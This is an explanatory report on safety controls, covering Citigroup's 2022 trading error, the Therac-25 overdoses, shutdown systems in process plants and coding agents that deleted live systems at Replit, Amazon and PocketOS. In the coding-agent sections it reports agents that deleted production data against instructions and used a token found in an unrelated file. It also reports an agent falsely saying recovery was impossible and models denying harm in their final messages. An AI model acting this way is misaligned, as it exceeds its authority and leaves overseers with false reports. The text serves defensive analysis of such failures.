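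Another hard block refused orders larger than 95% of a share's average daily trading volume, but only if they bypassed CitiSmart's algorithms. Had it applied to this basket, it would also have stopped every order. Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor check every attempt was meant to prevent this kind of gap.

The soft blocks had a different weakness, because they asked the person who had made the mistake to check it. The trader believed the sale was worth $58 million and had just seen a number that seemed to confirm it. The pop-up was also familiar. After a smaller error in November 2020, a trader on the same desk had indicated that such pop-ups appeared often because of problems with market data and price limits. An internal audit that year found that nobody was monitoring whether traders' overrides were appropriate. (The habit of approving prompts without reading them comes up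 again with coding agents.)

Within six seconds CitiSmart sent 284 alerts to people other than the trader, one for each order above $25 million. The team that normally watched for them was on leave, and the team covering for it did not escalate them. As European prices fell, the covering team phoned trading desks and read newswires to find out why. A second monitoring team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team sent an email about the remaining eight 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled, and followed up four hours later.

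The trader found the mistake first, at 9:07, when a risk screen showed a large and growing short position instead of the expected long one. Cancelling took another three and a half minutes. British rules require firms that trade by algorithm to have "kill functionality" that cancels all unexecuted orders immediately. Kill functionality limits further damage but cannot recover the $1.4 billion of shares already sold. It also depends on someone knowing that the firm is the cause, and Citigroup's monitors did not know this.

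### What a hard limit costs

A hard block can also lose money by stopping legitimate trades. In May 2018 a client asked Citigroup to buy and sell the same 3,516,027 shares at the day's closing price, to move a holding from another bank. Each order exceeded the exchange's limit of €20 million, so the exchange rejected both. Citigroup's staff noticed that the purchase had been rejected, split it in two and resubmitted the first part without a price limit. They noticed the rejected sale only after the closing auction. The unmatched purchase of 2 million shares pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

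The exchange's limit worked as intended. The loss came from the staff's improvised response to it, because the monitoring screen did not link the two orders and the trader had not told the monitoring staff about them. Citigroup later programmed CitiSmart to check exchange limits before sending an order. An agent that splits a refused payment into smaller ones would be doing what the staff did, which is another reason to keep a running total.

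Firms also raise limits because they fear blocking good trades. CitiSmart suspended trading in a share once its price had moved a set percentage. Citigroup raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices swing, and did not review it until after the 2022 error. At 15%, the control suspended only $2.4 billion of the mistaken orders. Citigroup restored the 5% setting four days after the error.

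The $4 billion hard limit that Citigroup added for whole baskets is almost 70 times the sale the trader intended, so a smaller error of the same kind could still get through. A tighter limit would catch more errors but would interrupt the desk's largest genuine trades. One compromise, as with large invoices, is a low limit that a second person can waive for a particular order.

This works only if traders cannot raise the limit themselves. In a Citigroup system that quoted prices to clients, traders changed the maximum trade size about 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021 without the required approval, and 31 of those changes were increases. The limit was in software, but the software did not prevent the traders from changing it.

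Removing a check because another system also performs it can be risky. In 2021, Citigroup switched off checks in its order router that CitiSmart also performed, and a bug disabled the router's check for duplicate orders at the same time. That May, the router began sending an exchange about 600 orders a second for one share. The exchange noticed before Citigroup, whose monitors had received no warning because the warnings came from the disabled check. The router had generated 1,066,493 orders by the time Citigroup's staff stopped it.

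### Regulators turn to AI traders

Firm-level controls have improved since then, at least among specialists. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money and found adequate pre-trade controls at all of them. Many blocked orders at an internal gateway, the point where Knight had no effective check. Firms generally introduced new algorithms slowly, and some began with small pilot trades. Weaknesses more often involved responsibility, as some firms had not clearly defined who owned which control. The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) disclosed that it had required two firms to attest formally to their progress.

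A limit inside one firm cannot stop AI agents at many firms from making the same trade at once. If agents at fifty firms react to the same news by selling the same shares, together they may cause a crash even though each order is well within its firm's limits. The Bank of England told members of parliament in April 2026 that it was testing for this herding behaviour, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

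The Bank's deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, went further that June in *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), which discussed how agents could change markets and payments. Seers (2026) reported for Reuters that the Bank had maintained for years that existing rules were sufficient, but Breeden now saw possible gaps. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* quotes her as saying that relying on a person to oversee every agent action is "unlikely to be realistic". The Bank was considering circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

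The Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, backed an AI kill switch in September, according to Popowicz (2026) in *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*. In November, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, warned that trading agents might also collude or make it harder to find buyers and sellers, according to Jakubowski (2026) in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*.

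It is unclear how soon this will matter. The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns* reported that Breeden said investors were still using AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but that the use of autonomous agents could grow quickly. Human traders interviewed for St. Clair's *Agentic traders ‘a long way off,’ say their human counterparts* (2026) expected to keep their jobs for a while, partly because of the risk of rogue agents. A market-wide switch would also do much more harm than a hard block at one firm, because it would stop the faulty agents and also every investor who urgently needed to sell for other reasons.

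## Medical and industrial machines: safety systems kept separate from control

A hospital cannot take back a dose of radiation. Engineers who build dangerous machines have therefore long assumed that the controller will sometimes fail. They add a separate safety system solely to stop the machine, and try to ensure that a fault in the controller cannot disable the safety system.

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine, had few safeguards separate from its control system. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses.

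### One machine, two beams

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the Therac-25 to treat tumours in two ways. For shallow tissue, the machine used an electron beam, which magnets spread over the treatment area. For deeper tissue, it fired the electrons at a target to produce X-rays. The X-ray mode needed about 100 times the beam current, because the filter that evened out the X-rays also absorbed much of them. A turntable rotated the right equipment into the beam's path. If the strong beam came on without the X-ray equipment in place, it could cause a fatal injury in less than a second.

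An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks that kept the beam off if the machine was not set up safely. Its computer was added to hardware that could run without one. In the Therac-25, the program that set up the machine also checked the setup. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, describe how AECL moved much of the earlier protection into software and decided not to duplicate all the old hardware.

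AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors. It put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justifying the figure.

### Eight seconds at the keyboard

The best-documented overdoses happened at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas. On 21 March 1986 a patient came for a 180-rad electron treatment on his back (the rad is an old unit of radiation dose, and a typical single treatment was about 200). The error developed as follows:

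1. The operator typed "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electron, a common slip because most patients received X-rays.
2. The software began setting the machine's bending magnets for X-rays, which took about eight seconds.
3. Within those eight seconds, the operator moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and returned to the bottom of the screen.
4. The software looked for changes only during the first part of the magnet setting. It missed the correction and kept the X-ray beam settings.
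5. Another part of the program did pick up the correction, and put the turntable in the electron position.
6. The screen showed the corrected prescription and "beam ready", and the operator turned on the beam.

Nothing in the software compared the beam settings with the turntable position. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54". The intense beam had overloaded the dose detectors, so the machine reported that it had delivered only 6 of the 202 units requested. The operator pressed "P" to proceed, and the beam hit the patient again as he was getting up to find help. The operator could not see or hear him, because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. He died five months later, and simulations suggested that he had received a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads.

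Pressing "P" was the normal response. The machine classed the fault as a "treatment pause", which the operator could clear with that key up to five times before having to reset the machine. Many messages were just the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, which the operator's manual did not explain. A therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. The Tyler operator testified that her training had mentioned "so many safety mechanisms" that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible. Like Citigroup's trader with 711 warnings, she had learned from experience that the messages rarely mattered.

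### Six overdoses and a wrong diagnosis

The investigators also had trouble believing that the machine was at fault:

| Date and place | Estimated dose in rads | Early explanation |
|---|---|---|
| June 1985, Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000, once or twice | AECL said the suspected fault was impossible |
| July 1985, Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Faulty switch on the turntable |
| December 1985, Yakima, Washington | Unknown, but lower than in 1987 | "Cause unknown" |
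| March 1986, Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Electric shock |
| April 1986, Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 in AECL's reconstruction | Software error |
| January 1987, Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | A different software error |

Three patients, one of whom already had terminal cancer, died from their overdoses or related complications. A fourth had severe radiation injuries but died of cancer.

After the Hamilton accident, AECL could not reproduce the supposed switch failure. It redesigned the switch system anyway and claimed that safety had improved by at least five orders of magnitude. A physicist at Yakima later wrote that staff had ruled out a machine fault in their first case partly because of that figure.

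Treatment records could have shortened the search. The Marietta machine's printout feature was turned off, so there was no paper copy of the treatment data. When users later asked for a printed audit trail, AECL replied that the computer had too little memory for one.

After the second accident at Tyler, Fritz Hager, the physicist there, and the operator repeated the keystrokes until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will. AECL's engineer could not reproduce it until Hager explained how fast to type.

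### The same bug in an older machine

The Therac-20 contained the same software error as the machine at Tyler. At the University of Chicago, physicist Frank Borger noticed that fuses blew and breakers tripped up to three times a week when a new class of students used the Therac-20. He traced this to unusual ways of editing the prescription. These edits triggered the software error, but the protective circuits kept the beam off, so the only results were blown fuses and tripped breakers.

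The interlocks also hid the bug, because nobody connected the blown fuses with a software error until the Tyler accidents gave Borger a reason to look. A plant or company that relies on a second safeguard therefore needs to investigate every time that safeguard trips, since the cause may be a fault in the first.

The last Yakima accident shows the limits of repairing individual bugs, because its cause was unrelated to the editing error at Tyler. The software skipped its check of the turntable whenever a counter was zero. The counter could hold numbers only up to 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. If the operator pressed "set" at that moment, the beam could come on with the turntable in a position meant only for aiming.

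In September 1985, a consultant for the Hamilton clinic recommended an independent sensor for the turntable's position, and Canadian regulators asked AECL for one that November. AECL did not announce one until February 1987. Four of the six overdoses happened after the consultant's report. The sensor would have directly addressed the last Yakima fault. It might not have been enough at Tyler, where the turntable was in a permitted position but the beam was wrong for that position.

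AECL's final plan therefore also included a circuit, independent of the software, that shut off the beam after one excessive pulse. Leveson and Turner quote Ed Miller of the US Food and Drug Administration, who could not say that AECL had found every software problem but was confident that the new hardware and software protections would prevent another catastrophe. AECL no longer had to prove the whole program correct for that claim to be credible.

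### A shutdown system with one job

Chemical plants and refineries apply the same principle on a larger scale. The control system keeps temperatures, pressures and flows within their normal range. A separate shutdown system, called a safety instrumented system, measures a few critical values and stops the process if one crosses a fixed limit. Ideally it has its own sensors, logic and actuators (the devices that close valves or cut power). If the control system's pressure gauge sticks at a normal reading, the shutdown system still has a working gauge.

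IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, is the general standard for electronic safety systems. IEC 61511 adapts it for process plants. *Safety Life Cycle Per IEC ISA 61511* diagrams the protection layers in order, from process design through controls, alarms, automatic shutdown and mechanical protection to the emergency services.

IEC 61508 rates safety systems that rarely have to act by their probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that they do not work when needed. It defines four safety integrity levels. A level 1 system fails between one time in ten and one time in a hundred, and each higher level is ten times more reliable.

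Suppose a shutdown valve gets stuck on average once in 50 years, and nobody notices until staff test it at the end of each year. A valve that sticks at a random time stays stuck for about six months, so it is out of action for half a year in every 50, or 1% of the time. If a dangerous surge in pressure occurs once in ten years, the accident rate is

0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 per year

or one accident in a thousand years. The calculation is valid only if the surge and the stuck valve are independent. The table changes one assumption at a time:

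| Arrangement | Average time between accidents |
|---|---|
| No shutdown system | 10 years |
| Shutdown system that fails one time in 100 | 1,000 years |
| Same, but staff test it every two years | 500 years |
| Same as the second row, but surges happen every year | 100 years |
| Same as the second row, but 5% of surges have a cause that also disables the shutdown system | 168 years |

The last row shows a common-cause failure, calculated with the formula for shared errors from the invoice example. A power cut might start the surge and also disable a valve that needs electricity to close. In its guidance, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) asks designers to explain how they keep systems independent when those systems share components, power supplies, wiring routes or maintenance staff. HSE asks designers to keep control and safety functions independent even when the safety function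 has a low integrity rating.

Designers also have to limit how much they trust the control system. Under the HSE rule, they must assume that a control system not designed to safety standards will have at least one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. HSE assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the right action one time in ten, or at best one time in a hundred if exceptional care has gone into alarms and training. An operator watching a screen can reduce how often the shutdown system has to act, but cannot replace it.

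### When attackers reach the safety network

The rating covers random faults, but an attacker, like the fraudster in the invoice example, can cause both failures at once. In August 2017, attackers targeted the safety controllers at a Saudi petrochemical refinery, according to MITRE's *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022). The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* attributes the attack to an employee of a Russian defence ministry research institute and unnamed accomplices, but these are allegations in an indictment that no court has tried.

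According to the indictment, the attackers designed their malware to disable the safety system while everything appeared normal. Instead, the malware caused a fault, and the safety system shut the refinery down twice. Because the controllers failed closed, the refinery lost production but avoided a worse outcome.

ICS-CERT's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2017), a malware analysis by the US government's response team for industrial systems, explains why disabling a safety controller does no immediate damage. The controller does not run the process, so a process that is working normally continues without it. Disabling the controller becomes dangerous when an attacker also makes the process malfunction.

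Putting safety and control systems on separate hardware gives little protection if an intruder can reach both through one network. Urgent Communications' *Indictment of Russian national offers glimpse into methodical targeting of energy firm* describes how attackers can use access to a company's office network to reach its industrial controls. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2017) warned that an attacker with access to the safety network could install and run malicious code. Schneider Electric advised customers to put its safety systems on isolated networks and never connect the computers that program them to any other network.

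The controllers also had a physical key switch, which prevented normal reprogramming unless someone turned it to "program". The switch acts as a permission boundary because a remote intruder cannot turn it by typing a command. But ICS-CERT acknowledged that plants whose processes change often may need to reprogram their safety systems frequently. Some also need live data from the safety controllers, which makes complete isolation difficult. A connection that only sends data out may be a workable compromise.

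### Government guidance on AI in plants

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* is voluntary advice on using AI in operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. Nine government agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its Australian counterpart, published it on 3 December 2025. It covers machine learning, large language models and agents.

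The guidance states that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, because AI may be too unreliable for critical decisions and may invent plausible but false information. It is more permissive about other uses, such as small predictive models that run inside local controllers and detect anomalies, balance loads or help maintain a known safe state. It places language models mainly in business networks, where they work on exported data.

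For AI that influences the equipment, CISA recommends several safeguards:

- Operators set safe limits and keep a person involved when AI actively controls equipment.
- The plant can return to conventional automation or manual control if the AI performs badly.
- Data moves out of the plant's network to the AI, which gets no permanent route back in.
- Logs record the AI's inputs and outputs under an identity distinct from those of people and other machines.

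The guidance warns that problems with active AI control can escalate before operators notice, and that operators may lose the manual skills they need when the AI fails. Both points weaken the case for relying on operators, especially given HSE's one-in-ten figure for them.

### AI inside a fixed envelope

The best argument for letting AI run equipment is that the shutdown system is already designed to handle a bad controller. Suppose an AI adjusts a reactor's temperature to save fuel, and an independent system cuts the heat at 180°C. If the AI makes a mistake, the plant usually just loses some production. Its engineers can keep the fuel savings without understanding every decision the model makes, just as the Therac-20's safety circuits worked without anyone understanding the software error.

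The envelope still has to cover the right hazards. At Tyler the beam settings were normal for X-rays and the turntable position was normal for electrons, so separate limits on each value would have allowed a lethal combination. An AI that searches for efficient settings may find combinations that no engineer thought to forbid. It may also run the plant closer to its limits and trigger the shutdown system more often. If surges rise from once in ten years to once a year, the table's accident rate rises tenfold, even though the shutdown system is equally reliable. A plant should count how often the shutdown system is triggered and return to the old controller if the rate rises.

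Putting a language model inside the safety system is much harder to justify. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than one time in a hundred, engineers need about 300 representative tests without a failure. For one in a thousand, they need about 3,000. A simulator can run that many, but real emergencies are rare, and it is hard to know whether the simulated ones resemble them. Each new version of the model may have to be tested again. CISA notes that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that critical infrastructure requires. Even if better models make fewer mistakes, a simple pressure switch is still far easier to test.

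Fixed limits can miss a fault that develops slowly while every reading stays in range. CISA expects software safety thresholds to shift towards detecting more sophisticated anomalies as operators gain experience. A cautious way to use AI for this detection is to let it request a shutdown but not let it block one, change the limits or restart the plant afterwards, so that its errors would mostly be false alarms.

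False alarms could still be expensive. If the AI wrongly requested a shutdown on one day in a thousand, it would stop the plant almost four times in ten years, a period with only one real surge. Stopping some processes is also risky, because the plant needs continued cooling or an injection of chemicals to stay safe. In those plants, the AI's request should probably go to an operator first, with the independent system still ready to act if the operator does nothing.

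## Coding agents that deleted live systems: Replit, Amazon and PocketOS

Software companies separate testing from live operation, much as a plant separates its control system from its shutdown system. Developers try out changes in a test environment, a copy of the system with its own data. Customers use the production environment, which holds the real data. A mistake in the test environment does little harm as long as nothing done there can affect production.

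A coding agent writes software, runs commands, reads the output and chooses the next command, often many times in a row with nobody watching. Its commands can use any credentials the developer has left accessible. Between July 2025 and April 2026, agents doing routine work reportedly deleted live systems at three companies, and a different control was missing each time.

### Eleven warnings in capital letters

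Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for people who start software businesses. In July 2025 he spent nine days building an app for it with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software from instructions in plain English. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted the app's live database during a "code and action freeze", when nothing was supposed to change. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

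The freeze existed only as text in a conversation. According to SaaStr, Lemkin's instructions included eleven warnings in capital letters, but Replit had no setting that could enforce them. The agent also did its development work in the same database the live site used, which Lemkin had not realised. When its queries came back empty, the agent ran destructive commands that acted directly on the live records.

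The missing control was a permission boundary between testing and production. With a separate test database, the same commands would have destroyed test records.

The agent then falsely told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. The Stack (2025) pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that covered database changes, and Lemkin recovered the data. The agent had no access to that documentation. A user who believed the message might have given up on recoverable data.

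SFist (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible" and offered a refund. Within days Replit was testing separate development and production databases, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. Replit also made restoring easier, gave the agent access to the company's documentation and added a planning mode in which the agent can talk but not change anything. SaaStr doubted that the planning mode was an enforceable freeze.

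Replit's documentation now describes stricter rules. The agent cannot modify the production database and can read it only through a read-only copy. Changes to the database's structure reach production only when the user publishes the app. Replit then flags changes that could remove data, offers a trial run on a copy and waits for approval. Replit's support staff can restore a whole production database for up to seven days after someone removes it.

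This protection applies only to the database that Replit manages, not to an outside database whose password is among the app's stored secrets. It was also incomplete under Replit's older system, where anyone who copied an app copied its database address too, so the copy and the original shared live data. Replit did not shut down those shared databases until June 2026, almost eleven months after Lemkin's loss.

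Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt the incident offline to test whether the shared database caused it. In their reconstruction, a user reports a broken search page during a freeze. The project's automated tests recreate a table in the live database, so an agent that runs them to check its repair wipes 1,206 records. A second version was identical except that the tests used a temporary database. Current models wiped the records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 sessions with the temporary one.

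That is good evidence that the shared database was a cause, but the route to the deletion is partly a reconstruction, since SaaStr describes destructive commands and no test suite. Wang and colleagues also tested two commercial coding tools, Codex CLI and Claude Code, in the same setup. Both asked for permission and deleted nothing in three sessions each. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because an agent that failed half the time would still have a one-in-eight chance of completing three sessions without failing.

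### Two accounts of 13 hours

The Amazon incident became public through anonymous sources, and Amazon disputes much of what they said. Jacobs's *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages* summarises the Financial Times' report. In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, let the company's coding agent Kiro change a live system without human intervention. Four people familiar with the matter said that the agent chose to delete and recreate the environment. The system, which customers use to examine their cloud spending, was interrupted for 13 hours in parts of mainland China. Some employees described an earlier outage involving another Amazon AI tool.

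Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It argued that a misconfigured role could have caused the same problem with any developer tool or with a person typing commands. It said the interruption was brief and affected one service, Cost Explorer, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. It called the claim of a second outage at AWS entirely false.

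The Financial Times published its report on 19 February 2026, and Amazon responded the next day. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* noted that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment, so the two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. An agent can delete a production environment only if its role allows it, so a badly configured role and the agent's action can both contribute to the same deletion. Both accounts involve access broader than intended, since Amazon told reporters that the engineer had more permissions than expected.

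Outside evidence doesn't settle the remaining questions. When Wang and colleagues reconstructed the reported deletion, one current model caused no harm in 30 repeated sessions. They don't treat this as a refutation, because the public reports include the harmful command but few details of the session that led to it.

The missing control was a second person's approval. Deleting and recreating a disposable environment is a sensible way to repair it, so the command itself might not look alarming. A colleague who knew the environment was live could have refused the command. Amazon later required peer review for production access, which is the same kind of segregation of duties used for payments.

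Peer review of an agent's commands would not cover every way an agent can contribute to an outage. In a later statement about unrelated failures on its retail site, Amazon said one involved an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Limits on the agent's permissions have no effect in a case like that, because a person carries out the harmful step.

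### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes the software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026 it lost its production database, a date that Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* gives. The founder's own account, by Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, sets out the sequence:

1. Cursor, a coding tool running the model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's test environment when it met a credential that did not match.
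2. The agent set about fixing the mismatch by deleting a volume, the virtual disk that holds a database.
3. It searched for a token that would authorise the deletion and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains.
4. It sent a single deletion request to Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. The token covered the whole account, so Railway's system accepted the request.
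5. The volume turned out to hold the production data. The deletion took nine seconds.

When asked why, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. The written rules it ran under prohibited unrequested destructive commands but did not prevent this one.

Such confessions deserve some caution because a model can generate a plausible explanation whether or not it is right, as the false message Lemkin received about recovery showed. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, one model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, omitted or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions. In this case, the hosting company's record at least confirms the request, the token and the volume.

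On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of them. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Newer backups seemed to have vanished too. Crane quoted Railway's documentation, which said that wiping a volume also deletes its backups. Abdelwahab gave Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent used an older programming interface that extended the deletion to the backups, so they looked unavailable on the customer's screen. But Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case a data centre fails, whether or not the customer has set up backups.

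Railway recovered the database, as Crane announced on 27 April. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) described the data as restored, apparently in full. Abdelwahab doesn't say which copy the engineers used.

Several reports from before the recovery are therefore wrong about the outcome. Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, treated the most recent three months of data as permanently lost. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* said that PocketOS could not fully recover the data from those months. Both followed Crane's post, written about 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible. The deletion still caused real disruption, because rental clerks had customers at the counter on Saturday and the data did not return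 until Monday.

Railway's dashboard already held every volume deletion for 48 hours, during which the customer could undo it, but its programming interface deleted volumes at once. People mostly use the dashboard, while agents and scripts mostly use the programming interface, so the protection was missing where a fast, unattended mistake was most likely. Railway's *Changelog #0288* records the fix, which extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the programming interface. Railway also delayed the deletion of backups.

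The other missing control was a credential with limited access. Crane complained that every Railway token was in effect a master key, and that customers had asked for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab replied that Railway did offer tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment, but that its screens did not make these options obvious and the easiest path produced the broadest token. Railway promised to review those screens.

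Both may be right. The narrower tokens Abdelwahab lists are limited by where they work, and he mentions none limited to one kind of action. A token confined to the test environment would have prevented this deletion. But PocketOS wanted to manage domains, presumably including those of its live service, and a production token that can change a domain might still be able to delete a disk.

### Delays, copies, narrow keys and previews

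The companies' repairs combine five mechanisms, which stop different failures.

| Mechanism | Failure it stops | Failure it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Separate test and production systems | A test command that reaches live data | A mistake by someone with legitimate production access |
| Narrow credential | An action outside the task, or a stolen key used elsewhere | A wrong action that the task's own permissions allow |
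| Staged changes | A change that nobody has seen before it takes effect | A careless approval, or a route that skips the stage |
| Delayed deletion | A mistaken deletion that someone notices in time | Data altered or emptied in place |
| Isolated backup | Loss of the original and everything stored with it | Data newer than the last backup, and the downtime |

Delayed deletion works only if somebody notices the mistake before the delay ends. A 48-hour delay that starts at 6 p.m. on Friday ends at 6 p.m. on Sunday, before most offices reopen. Staff will probably notice a missing booking system in that time, but they may not notice a missing archive. A seven-day delay covers a weekend and most short absences, but it also means storing unwanted data for longer. A delay on deleting disks would not have helped Lemkin, because the agent destroyed the contents of his database and left the database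 itself in place.

A backup's usefulness depends on how old it is and who can delete it. If a company makes a copy every night, a failure at a random moment loses 12 hours of data on average and 24 at worst. With a copy every three months, the average loss is about six weeks. A backup in the same volume as the original gives almost no protection against deletion of the volume, since one command removes both. The remedy for this common-cause failure is to keep the copy under a credential that the agent never holds.

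A credential can be limited by environment, resource, type of action and duration. Railway's newer connection for agents uses short-lived tokens, limits them to projects the customer selects, and offers the agent a fixed list of tools. Abdelwahab concludes that an agent cannot go rogue through it. That may hold for the connection itself, but an agent that can run commands on the developer's computer can still find an old token in a file, as PocketOS's agent did, so customers also have to revoke their old tokens.

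Staging changes for review likewise fails if an agent can bypass it. Railway already collected changes made on the dashboard into a list that the customer could review before anything took effect, but the agent's direct request bypassed the list. Even when changes are staged, the protection depends on careful review. Under Replit's publishing process, a user who renames a column and overlooks the question about it loses that column's data.

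Wang and colleagues tested such defences in their rebuilt incidents. With limits on the agent's tools, such as narrow credentials, lists of permitted actions and spending caps, harm still occurred in 26 of 730 sessions across five models. The researchers then varied the scenarios to get round each limit, for example by putting data at an address that a rule did not list, and harm occurred in 98 of 352 sessions. The weak limits were rules that match the wording or form of an action. Withholding a database password from the agent is harder to get round by rephrasing.

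No harm occurred in 135 sessions when a simulated user had to confirm each risky action, but confirmation also reduced task completion. One model, GPT-5.6-luna, finished 7 of 27 tasks (26%) with confirmation, compared with 40% with no defence. Real users also get tired and approve things they have not read, which the simulated user never did.

### Losses from July to December 2026

Similar losses continued after these repairs, mostly among individuals with fewer safeguards than a company. In July a developer gave Claude Opus 5 direct access to the live database of a personal website. According to SecurityLab.ru (2026), a Russian security news site, the agent ran a database tool that needs a scratch database, which the tool empties before use, and gave it the live database's address instead. The tool reset all 22 tables, though backups and other sources held most of the data.

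The command was a request to compare two versions of the database's structure, so a filter for words such as "delete" or "drop" would have let it through. A read-only password would have stopped it regardless of its wording.

In August the same model mistook a developer's profile directory for a temporary folder and deleted it while making a backup, Tom's Hardware reported in *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup*.

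In a September case, a developer had asked Claude Code to work on copies and leave the originals alone. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reported that the test copy contained 614 links that looked like folders but pointed back to the live files. When the agent cleared out the copy, the deletion followed the links and removed 48,218 live files in under two minutes. It also emptied the project's version history, which was on the same computer and had no remote copy. Working on a separate copy did not protect the originals because the agent's account could still write to them.

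In November, Claude deleted a University of Chicago law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes when asked to update page numbers. The professor recovered everything from Dropbox, which keeps copies on its own servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. The agent's mistake was about as crude as the others, but the professor lost much less because a second copy existed elsewhere.

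One widely reported loss may not have been caused by an AI agent. In October the Swedish channel TV4 postponed a season of the reality show *The Challenge* to 2027 because the edited episodes had disappeared. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* relayed claims by a newspaper's sources that an AI agent with access to the production company's server had erased them. TV4 investigated and blamed "the human factor" instead. The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge* adds that TV4's programme director named the failed backup as the main problem. The backup failure is undisputed and would have mattered whether a person or an agent deleted the files. The raw footage survived, so editors could start again.

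Wang and colleagues collected 63 qualifying agent incidents from 2025 and 136 from the first ten months of 2026. Incidents without an attacker rose from 13 to 77. Publicity and wider use probably account for part of the increase, so the figures do not show that the average agent has become more dangerous.

### Ordinary access errors?

Amazon argued that a badly configured role is dangerous with any tool, and that argument applies to all three incidents. Security specialists said much the same about PocketOS. One of them, Darren Guccione, called the incident "an access control failure enabled by unconstrained autonomy" in ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*.

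The experiments give this view considerable support. Five current models caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions when the hazard was present, and in at most 1% when Wang and colleagues removed it. Differences between the rebuilt incidents explained 75% of the variation in harm, compared with 2% for differences between the models. Of 72 incidents with real-world harm, 62 involved no attacker. A company that can make only one repair should fix the agent's access, since that works whichever model it uses.

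But the 2% figure comes from comparing AI models with one another. No human developers took part, so the experiment cannot show that a person would have made the same mistakes as often, and there are reasons to doubt it. A person repairing a test environment would rarely search unrelated files for a key and then use it to delete a disk. Abdelwahab argues that agents move faster than people, take more steps and work from an interpretation of the task that can drift. Wang and colleagues examined 164 harmful sessions. In 64 of them, the agent had read output that revealed the hazard before it acted, but it did not mention the hazard in its own text before acting in any of the 164.

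An agent's speed adds risk even if the agent is exactly as careful as a person. Suppose that a person or an agent with an overly broad credential issues one disastrous command in every 100,000. A developer who runs 50 commands a day would issue one about every eight working years, while an agent that runs 5,000 a day would issue one about every 20 days. These rates are invented for illustration, but they show why permissions that caused no trouble for years can lead to a disaster soon after an agent starts using them.

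The deletions required both the access error and the agent's mistake, much as the Therac-25 overdoses required both a software bug and a missing interlock. Calling the incidents ordinary is misleading about the risk, because it implies that access rules written for people are still good enough for agents, though the description is a reasonable guide to what to repair first.

Better models also help, but less. Wang and colleagues later tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 63 of the rebuilt incidents. It caused harm in 12% of sessions, compared with 15% to 35% for the five earlier models on the same incidents. Amazon seems to have acted on both causes. Jacobs reports that it gave staff more training in using its AI tools, alongside peer review for production access.

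## An experiment: separating planning, approval, execution and audit

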